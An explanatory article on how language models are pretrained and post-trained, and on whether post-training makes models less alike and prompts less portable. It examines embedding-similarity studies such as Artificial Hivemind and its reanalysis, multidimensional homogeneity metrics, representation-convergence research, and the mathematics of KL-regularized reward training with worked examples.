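# Whether post-training makes language models less alike and their prompts less portable

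## How language models are trained and what the claim says

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train models in two broad phases. Pretraining, on trillions of tokens of mostly public text, produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model responds.

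Developers start with similar text and similar networks, so people who build products on language models tend to attribute the differences between models to post-training. Many also say these differences have grown so much that a prompt written for one model no longer suits another. This view combines several claims, and separating them requires some detail about what each stage of training does.

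### Pretraining

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The kettle boiled, so she turned off the gas." To predict the last word, the network receives only the earlier words, and it might give "gas" a probability of 0.3, "stove" 0.2 and "moon" almost nothing. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make "gas" more probable. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the whole phase as this step repeated to reduce prediction error over a large text collection. Training in this phase treats questions like any other text, so a base model that receives "What is the capital of Peru?" may continue with "Lima" or with four more quiz questions, because web pages contain both.

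*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete training run for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretraining mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which about 76% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Training the larger model took 56 days, with about 47 spent on pretraining and its follow-up stages and the other nine on post-training.

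Pretraining and post-training are no longer clearly separate. Ettinger and colleagues follow pretraining with "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens, which deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, and then with a shorter stage on long documents, all before post-training begins. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pretraining corpus in which nearly 17% of the data is problem-solving with explicit reasoning. The midtraining data include records of software agents at work, in the same chat format that the finished model uses. A recent "base model" has therefore often been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so comparing it with its post-trained version only partly isolates the effect of assistant training.

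### Post-training

Current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. For the prompt "Make this polite: send me the file", the example response might be "Could you send me the file when you have a moment?" The training rule is the same as in pretraining, except that usually only the response tokens count. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the example response $y$ given the prompt $x$. After many such pairs, "Could you" becomes a likely opening for that kind of request. The model also picks up the length, layout and tone of the examples, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. SFT for the 7-billion-parameter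 reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million examples.

Preference optimization uses two responses to the same prompt. To "Is raw cookie dough safe?", the preferred response might be two sentences about eggs and flour, and the rejected one a rambling history of baking. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model first learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model then generates fresh answers and trains on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, by minimizing

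$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely the model is kept to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's increases relative to the same ratio under the frozen copy.

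The contrast between the preferred and rejected responses can matter more than the quality of the preferred one. Ettinger and colleagues took their preferred responses from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and their rejected ones from a Qwen3 model about a fiftieth of the size. Training their own model to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

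Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses, because the model samples several answers to each prompt and a program checks them. For example, if the model samples eight answers to "What is 17 × 24?" and two reach 408, the checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The version that Ettinger and colleagues use then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the training code drops the group.

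*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the source of the text as the main difference between the two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), experts write the responses, while in reinforcement learning the model generates its own. A checker that tests only whether the answer is 408 also rewards terse and chatty responses equally. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper built on the Olmo models, defines RLVR strictly, as reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model. In practice, developers mix fixed rules with model-based scoring. The Olmo 3 runs use exact checks for mathematics, test cases for code and another language model as the judge for general chat.

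The order of the training stages also varies. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The K2 Team trains five copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, each on a different domain, merges their weights into one model and then applies SFT. It does not use reinforcement learning for two of its mid-sized models.

### What developers share and what is their own

Public web text is the most obvious thing language models have in common. Common Crawl, Wikipedia and arXiv papers appear in both the Olmo 3 and the K2-Horizon corpora. Nearly all of these models are also variants of the Transformer, a 2017 network design, and three of the K2-Horizon models copy their depth, width and attention layout from Qwen3 models of matching size. Tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, can be reused too, and Olmo 3's derives from one that OpenAI published.

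Developers also train on outputs from one another's models. Ettinger and colleagues generated many of their SFT responses with QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, and with DeepSeek R1. The K2 Team relied mainly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 for its SFT data, and on Qwen3 and an open OpenAI model for more than a trillion tokens of mathematics in pretraining. This text carries over quirks of the models that generated it. In one snapshot of the K2 data, 9.2% of examples referred to a "desired oververbosity" level that no instruction in the example had mentioned. In other examples, the assistant called itself Claude or ChatGPT. The K2 Team filters out both quirks, but it can only filter out those that someone has noticed. Example data is therefore only partly private to each developer.

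Each developer still chooses its own examples and rewards. For questions that have an answer, the K2 Team gives a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining. Under these rewards, guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the chance of being right exceeds one in four. A developer that set the reward for declining at 0.5 should expect its model to decline more often.

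Written rules of behaviour also differ. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic tunes its Claude models toward values that it sets out in a document it calls a constitution, but it disclosed little else about how it built Claude Opus 5. So for the leading closed models, much of the division between shared and private ingredients is inferred from open projects like these two.

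Finally, developers choose the tools and harness that a model works with during training. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and working loop. A model can come to depend on the harness it was trained with. To guard against this, the K2 Team randomizes tool names, parameter names, descriptions and system prompts across training tasks, so that the model has to read the description it is given. Tests after merging still showed weaknesses with unfamiliar harness formats, which the last round of SFT targeted.

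### Prompts, system prompts and temperature

A prompt is the text a model receives when it is used. It changes the model's output but not its weights. The effect can be large. Türkoğlu cites OpenAI's GPT-3, whose accuracy on a trivia test rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt included worked examples.

Most products split the prompt into a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the product's builder, and a user message, which holds the current request. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the system prompt describes the model as a coding assistant that specializes in Python, and the user asks how to sort a list of dictionaries. A chat template joins the two parts into one sequence of tokens before the model receives them, and adds special markers to show where each part begins. Templates differ between developers, so two developers' models given the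 same prompt receive somewhat different input, each in the format it was trained on.

The software picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how much. It makes each probability $p$ proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At zero the software always takes the most probable token. Türkoğlu calls this deterministic, though on real hardware small numerical differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. Developers use different settings. Ettinger and colleagues test their models at 0.6, while the K2 Team uses 1.0 for all but its smallest model. Any comparison of how varied two models' answers are has to use the same temperature for both or account for the difference.

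### The claim and its four parts

CodeRabbit's blog post *The end of one-sized-fits-all prompts* (2025) states the popular view clearly. The company sells automated code review and runs its product on models from several developers. It argues that two models current at the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, had diverged in fundamental ways because different "post-training cookbooks have fundamentally changed the direction of each model class." According to CodeRabbit, Sonnet comments widely and uses about twice as many words, while Codex proposes compact, local patches. CodeRabbit also found that Claude responded well to emphatic orders such as "DO" and "DO NOT", and GPT-5 to general guidance. It concludes that a prompt for one will not work "as is" on the other.

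CodeRabbit has used these models heavily, and there is no reason to doubt that it saw these differences. But the post reports internal testing without giving the results, and it doesn't compare any earlier pair of models or look at base models. It is decent evidence that two products differed in late 2025, but it does little to establish a trend or a cause. CodeRabbit also benefits commercially if people believe that choosing and prompting models takes expertise.

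The view contains four claims:

1. Leading models now differ from one another more than leading models used to.
2. Post-training is the cause.
3. A prompt written for one model now loses more when it moves to another than it would have in the past.
4. The third claim follows from the first: prompts travel worse because the models have grown apart.

The first and third claims are about change, so comparing one pair of models at a single point in time cannot establish either. The second could be false even if the first is true, because models could become less alike before post-training begins if developers pretrain them on different synthetic text. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pretraining tokens, for example, are synthetic.

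The third could be true without the first, for instance if product prompts have become longer and more closely fitted to one model's weaknesses. Prompts can also become outdated between models from the same company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. This advice concerns successive models from one developer, so it doesn't show whether different developers' models have become less alike.

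A bug in the K2 project shows what is wrong with the fourth claim, which people rarely state separately, perhaps because it sounds like common sense. An airline-booking tool required a passenger's birth date in a field named "dob", but a software fault left the field names out of the description the model received. The model sometimes filled in "date_of_birth" instead, and the tool rejected the call. Repairing the descriptions raised accuracy on a standard test of tool use from 74.65% to 76.98%. If one model explained every booking in three paragraphs and another answered in a line, both would still be liable to guess the wrong name from the faulty description. Adding a sentence with the right name would help both without making their prose more alike, because it would supply a fact that neither had.

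Other instructions compensate for a model's habit, and these are less likely to remain useful with a different model. Developers often told earlier Claude models to check their work. Claude Opus 5 does more of this without being told, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic now advises removing such instructions because they make the model check too much. CodeRabbit's remedy fits this distinction better than its headline does, because it keeps one core prompt that defines the task for every model and adds small model-specific parts for style, formatting and examples.

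## What it means for two models to be similar

Suppose someone asks two models to name a sailing boat, a hundred times each. If both always answer "Serenity", each repeats itself and the two are alike. If one always answers "Serenity" and the other always "Windchaser", each still repeats itself, but they have nothing in common. If both spread their answers evenly over the same fifty names, neither repeats itself often, but you couldn't tell from the answers which model wrote them. Within-model similarity is how alike one model's repeated responses to the same prompt are, and between-model similarity is how alike different models' responses to that prompt are. The first can be high or low whatever the second is.

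Models can also be similar in content but different in form, or the reverse. Two models might both advise blotting a wine stain and rinsing it with cold water, one in a single sentence and the other under a heading, in a numbered list that ends with an offer of more help. The difference doesn't matter to someone who wants a second opinion, but it matters a lot to a program that expects one plain sentence. A claim that models have "diverged" could refer to either content or form.

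### Embedding distance, step by step

Researchers usually compare open-ended responses with an embedding distance. They pass each response through an encoder, a separate neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector). Encoder training places texts with related meanings close together. The researchers then compute the cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$, which depends on the angle between them:

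$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The distance is one minus this value. Real encoders use hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, but this example uses three. The vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) both have length 1. Multiplying them position by position and adding gives 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. If the second vector were (0, 0.6, 0.8) instead, the similarity would be 0.36 and the distance 0.64.

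The last step is to average the similarity scores over pairs of responses. Within-model similarity is the average over the 1,225 pairs among fifty responses from one model. Between-model similarity is the average over the 2,500 cross-model pairs from two models with fifty responses each.

When all vectors have length 1, the average similarity between two models' responses equals the dot product of the models' mean vectors. A model's average similarity to itself is roughly the squared length of its own mean vector, which is short when the responses scatter widely. So a model with widely scattered responses can score as more similar to a model with consistent responses than to itself, and this does happen in real data.

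### The Artificial Hivemind result

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They filtered WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, down to about 26,000 open-ended English queries. From these they chose 100, including "Write a metaphor involving time" and a request for a short description of a line of iPhone cases. They gave the 100 prompts to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the strongest or largest. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, up to that combined probability. They encoded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

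When a single model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model and prompt combinations. The figure for the full list of models is lower, about 70%, because the list contains many small models, whose responses vary more. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 exceeded 0.8 on only 24% of prompts, compared with 74% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The small model's greater variation is not necessarily a strength, since a weak model's answers can also vary because some are off topic.

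The averages between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with a late-2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they used some of the same phrases for the iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues treat the similarity between models as the more serious finding, and they warn that combining several models may not yield real diversity. But their full results also include each model's similarity to itself, which makes the between-model scores look less striking. GPT-4o scored 0.88 with itself, 0.81 with DeepSeek-V3, 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.72 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.89 with itself. On average, a second answer from the same large model was clearly closer to the first than an answer from another developer's model was.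 But the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one of the smallest models, scored slightly higher with an older, somewhat larger Qwen model (0.685) than with itself (0.677).

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 responses that the 25 models gave to each prompt, picked out the 50 most similar to one another, and counted the models that produced them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if the models' responses did not overlap at all, and from about 22 if they were drawn at random from the pool. Eight is closer to full separation than to full mixing, but the comparison is rough because the most similar responses are not a random draw.

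Rewording the prompt made little difference to how similar the responses were. In a side experiment with 30 prompts and 42 models, the average similarity was 0.82 among responses to the same wording and 0.78 between responses to the original and responses to a paraphrase.

### Similar compared with what?

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null baseline, the similarity to expect if nothing unusual were going on. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with pairs of responses drawn at random from the whole pool. These pairs, which nearly always answered different prompts, all scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This baseline is very easy to beat because responses to the same prompt share a topic. Two strangers who each write three sentences about biofuels will both mention fuel, crops and emissions, so their texts will be far closer to each other than either is to a birthday message for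 a colleague, even if the strangers don't think alike.

In September 2026 other researchers reanalysed the result with a stricter baseline, the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For "Write a metaphor involving time", one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. The researchers used responses to 50 of the prompts from 43 of the original models, shared by the original authors. To find pairs with different ideas, they used an algorithm to group the responses to each prompt by their embeddings, then compared responses from different groups. For 15 of the prompts, they also had Claude Fable 5 read the text of 100 responses and assign each to one core idea, without using embeddings.

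The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Only about 0.05% of pairs from different prompts score above 0.8, but 32% of the different-idea pairs did by the first method and 20% by the second. Embedding similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two responses share an idea. For a given prompt, a same-idea pair has a higher similarity than a different-idea pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

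Some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs. Those same-prompt pairs were repeated answers from the same model, sampled in a way meant to increase variety (a temperature of 2.0, with the least probable tokens removed). The remaining excess is therefore mainly evidence that each model repeats itself. This measure gives weaker evidence that different models converge, because the between-model averages range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the same as the different-idea medians. The comparison is rough because it sets averages for whole models beside medians over pairs, and because the different-idea baseline varies a great deal from prompt to prompt.

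The time metaphors are better evidence of convergence because the ideas can be counted. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The reanalysis rejects the second cluster, since 90.2% of the original responses compared time to a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The reanalysis also included 750 new responses from 15 mostly newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The river appeared in 80.5% of these, and in 85.1% of those that offered a single metaphor. This corrects the description of the hivemind but hardly refutes it, since one dominant idea shared by three developers' models is more uniform than two would be.

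There are two reasons not to generalize from the river example. First, time is one of the more extreme topics. When the researchers tried 12 topics and labelled a sample of the answers by idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but 23% of those about nature. Second, nobody has collected a matching set of answers from people. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, and people might also choose it more than any other. Human answers are now hard to collect. The researchers tried a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

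Jiang and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They accept that some convergence is statistically expected and that text embeddings may miss some of the creative variation in responses. They also leave open whether pretraining, post-training or something else causes the similarity. The paper still lacks a human baseline, but its discussion is more cautious than its title.

The metaphor data also allow a cleaner split between the two kinds of similarity. Define the spread of a set of responses as the average embedding distance over all pairs, counting each response paired with itself. If every model contributes the same number of responses, and all vectors have length 1, then

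$$\text{total spread}=\text{average spread within models}+\text{spread between models' mean vectors}$$

Averaged over the 12 topics, the total was 0.341 and the within-model part was 0.191. The remaining 0.150, or 44% of the total, is the between-model part. It would be close to zero if the 15 models were interchangeable, so these models were clearly distinguishable, even though most of them mentioned a river when asked about time.

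The models differ partly in format. Three of the four Google models usually answered the time prompt with several metaphors to choose from, and none of the five OpenAI models ever did. A single embedding score combines differences in format with differences in ideas.

### Measuring content and form separately

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, replace a single similarity score with 25 metrics. Their opening example compares two responses to a request for an example of a linear graph, a set of points joined in a line. One is a long, formatted lesson with properties, applications and related concepts. The other is a few short paragraphs and wrongly requires every point to have two neighbours, which describes a closed loop. The two responses have an embedding similarity of 0.852, but on a scale from 1 to 5, three human raters gave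 them an average of 2 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

Four of the metrics compare what the responses say, at different levels of detail:

- Embedding similarity compares the two responses as wholes.
- InfoMatch compares them sentence by sentence. For each sentence in one response it finds the closest sentence in the other, and it averages these similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Suppose a short answer has a good match for everything it contains (0.9), but much of a longer answer has no counterpart in the short one (0.6). The combined score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72.
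- BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts shared runs of up to four words.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both responses in the same order, allowing gaps.

The other 21 cover vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Some take the difference in a single number, such as length or reading level. Others compare distributions, such as the proportions of nouns, verbs and other word types. Several are yes-or-no features, such as whether a response contains a list. For two of these, a language model labels whether a response opens with a pleasantry such as "Great question" and whether it closes with a stock phrase such as "I hope this helps".

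To find out which metrics match human perception, Qiu and colleagues asked eight fluent English speakers to rate 90 pairs of responses that covered a broad range of embedding similarity, with three raters per pair. The raters first gave only an overall impression of similarity. A day later, they rated the same pairs again, once for meaning and once for form. The delay and the order matter because the raters didn't know about this distinction when they gave their first ratings.

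Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement in ordering and 0 is none. InfoMatch reached 0.606. Both metrics use the same encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so InfoMatch probably does better because it compares sentences instead of whole responses. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.140 with the ratings for form, which is not statistically significant.

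Ninety pairs is a small sample, and raters agreed much less about meaning than about form. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. Noisy ratings limit how well any metric can correlate with them, so the correlation of 0.417 may understate how well embeddings capture meaning. Noise can't explain the result for form, where raters were fairly consistent and embeddings still barely tracked their judgments.

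Layout may also affect people's overall sense of similarity. Qiu and colleagues edited three pairs of responses with dissimilar content so that both responses in each pair had headers, bullet points, emphasis, and stock openings and closings. Raters scored these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary pairs with dissimilar content, but slightly more similar overall on average. Three pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests caution in interpreting users' reports that two chatbots "feel" the same or different.

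### One set of models, opposite answers

Qiu and colleagues then applied all 25 metrics to 18 models (153 pairs). The set includes lightweight commercial models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because estimating within-model similarity takes at least 30 responses per prompt, which would have cost too much with the largest models. They took 300 prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection and used the same sampling settings, but removed instructions about style and format so that each model would use its defaults.

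Raw distances on different metrics are not comparable, since a difference of 0.2 in embedding distance has nothing to do with a difference of 0.2 in the use of lists. Qiu and colleagues therefore put each metric on a common scale:

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between responses from the same model to the same prompt. $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between different models' responses to the same prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance between responses drawn at random across prompts and models. $N$ is 1 when different models' responses to a prompt are as close as two responses from the same model, and 0 when they are no closer than random responses.

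For embeddings, the three distances are 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within models, so

$$N=\frac{0.895-0.176}{0.895-0.101}=\frac{0.719}{0.794}\approx 0.905$$

By this measure the models are nearly alike. For closing phrases, the distance is simply the share of pairs in which one response has a stock closing and the other does not. It is 0.327 for random pairs, 0.304 between models and 0.100 within models:

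$$N=\frac{0.327-0.304}{0.327-0.100}=\frac{0.023}{0.227}\approx 0.10$$

By this measure, the same models differ sharply. In 10% of pairs of responses from the same model, one response has a stock closing and the other doesn't. For pairs from different models, the figure is 30%. This pattern arises when some models nearly always add a closing and others almost never do. For example, if one model adds it to 90% of its responses and another to 5%, then 86% of pairs with one response from each model will differ, compared with only 18% of pairs from the first model.

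Most of the other metrics fall somewhere in between:

| Metric | What it compares | $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Whole-response vectors | 0.905 |
| List use | Whether each response contains a list | 0.700 |
| ROUGE-L | Words in the same order | 0.505 |
| Response length | Length | 0.433 |
| Emphasis use | Whether each response uses bold or italics | 0.364 |
| BLEU | Shared runs of up to four words | 0.341 |
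| Lexical diversity | How varied the vocabulary is | 0.332 |
| Opening phrases | Whether each response starts with a pleasantry | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | Whether each response ends with a stock phrase | 0.101 |

Embedding similarity has the highest $N$ of all 25 metrics, so a researcher who uses it alone will find these models more alike than with any other metric. In Qiu and colleagues' summary, the models "say similar things in different words".

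$N$ also has a baseline problem. The distance between two responses falls from $D_{\text{random}}$ for a random pair to $D_{\text{inter}}$ for a pair that shares a prompt, and then to $D_{\text{intra}}$ for a pair that also shares a model. $N$ is therefore the fraction of the total drop that comes from sharing the prompt. Embeddings score high because the gist of a response depends mostly on the question, while stock closings score low because they depend mostly on which model is answering. If a feature didn't depend on the prompt at all, $N$ would be near zero even if the models differed only slightly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are an imperfect reference for such features, so they treat $N$ as a relative ranking and report the raw distances next to it.

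For embeddings, the random pairs are much the same undemanding baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. Replacing 0.895 with 0.29, roughly the distance between same-prompt answers that express different ideas, would lower $N$ from 0.905 to about 0.6. That number is only illustrative, because the 0.29 comes from a different encoder and set of models. But it suggests that much of the near-identity on the embedding measure comes from the models answering the same question.

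None of this contradicts what CodeRabbit saw in its two coding models. CodeRabbit complained mostly about form, including length, and the 18 models also differ noticeably in length. Two models can recommend the same fix for a bug but need different instructions to keep the explanation to two lines.

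## How reward training could push models apart or together

Reward training makes some of a model's answers more probable and others less. If two developers train similar models this way, the models could become more alike or less alike. The arguments for each outcome rest on several premises, many of which researchers can test separately.

### The argument for convergence

The case for expecting models to grow alike runs as follows:

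1. Developers pretrain on largely the same public text.
2. Pretraining has one ideal result, a model that gives every next token its true probability, and better models come closer to it.
3. Reward training adds tasks with right answers. Few ways of answering pass every check, so models that pass the same checks end up answering alike.
4. Models therefore become more alike as they improve.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested something close to step 2. They measured how much next-token predictions differed between copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights. They compared five copies at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

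The copies became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, when they had learned little beyond how common each word is. They then moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, as they learned to use context, and slowly came together again after that. The larger models came together faster, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Prediction error fell throughout, so models can improve while becoming less alike. The copies agreed best on frequent words and on function words such as "the". On rare words, they agreed less at the end than before training began.

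The effect of size supports the convergence argument, though all of these models are very small by current standards. Step 3 is weaker because it holds only for what the checks cover, and a check on the final answer does not constrain length or tone.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A more ambitious version of the argument concerns networks' internal representations, the vectors into which they turn each input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some process images and others process text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things.

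Huh and colleagues argued that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. They also argued that a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best solution, so two large networks should both find it, while two small ones end up with different imperfect solutions. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) summarizes a further argument that the usual training method tends to find simple representations.

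Their main measurement uses 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others whose vectors were nearest to it in a vision model, then the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model. If three of those captions belonged to the ten pictures, the score was 0.3. The overall score was the average over all the pictures. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike.

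Two papers from 2026 undercut much of this evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in the vectors, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched across networks, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above this baseline. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, and Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to that agreement.

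*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models' agreement on nearest neighbours depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be some other vehicle, so two models can agree because there is nothing better to choose. With 15 million pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, so the two kinds of model share broad categories, but they organize the details differently. Stronger language models had tended to match vision models better, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

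These objections weaken the claim about language models less than their titles suggest, because they mostly concern agreement between images and text. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew. The larger problem is that similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour, or the reverse. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, point out that outputs may become more alike while internal representations remain distinct. Two models could also represent raw cookie dough as similar to the same foods and still differ on whether to open a reply with "Great question".

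### The argument for divergence

Reinforcement learning could also push models apart, because it trains each model on its own samples. Suppose two models can solve the same geometry problems, one usually with coordinates and the other usually with angles, and the checker accepts both methods. The first model gets most of its rewards for solutions that use coordinates. Training then makes coordinates more probable, so they appear even more often in the next round of samples. The same happens with angles in the other model.

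Reward training can therefore turn a behavior's early lead, which may be accidental, into a lasting tendency. Developers also reward different things, such as brevity or a willingness to decline requests, which adds differences that aren't accidental. If this is right, models that start out similar will become less alike as reward training continues.

Both arguments sound reasonable, and the mathematics of reward training is compatible with both.

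### The formula for the best reward-trained model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The training then maximizes

$$\text{average reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the old one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence.

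At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward, has the same value for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilt of the reference model, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof.

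Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Lab A gives answer 1 a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0. Multiplying answer 1's probability by $e^{1/0.5}\approx 7.39$ gives weights of 3.69, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 4.19, gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The penalty keeps the probability of answer 1 below 1. Always giving answer 1 would score 0.65 on the combined objective, compared with 0.72 for this mixture and 0.5 for the unchanged reference model.

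Lab B starts with the same reference model but rewards answer 2, and its trained model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, measures how much probability would have to move to turn one model into the other. Between the two labs' models, it rises from 0 to 0.71. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, $\beta=2$, the same difference in rewards would separate the models by only 0.20.

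Suppose the labs start with different models. Lab A's is the same as before, and lab B's gives the three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows the results if both labs reward answer 1, and if both accept either answer 1 or answer 2. $\beta$ is 0.5 throughout.

| Starting models | Rewarded answers | Lab A's model after | Lab B's model after | Distance before | Distance after |
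|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | A rewards 1, B rewards 2 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.17, 0.76, 0.07 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Different | Both reward 1 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.17, 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Different | Both reward 1 and 2 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.03 | 0.36, 0.60, 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

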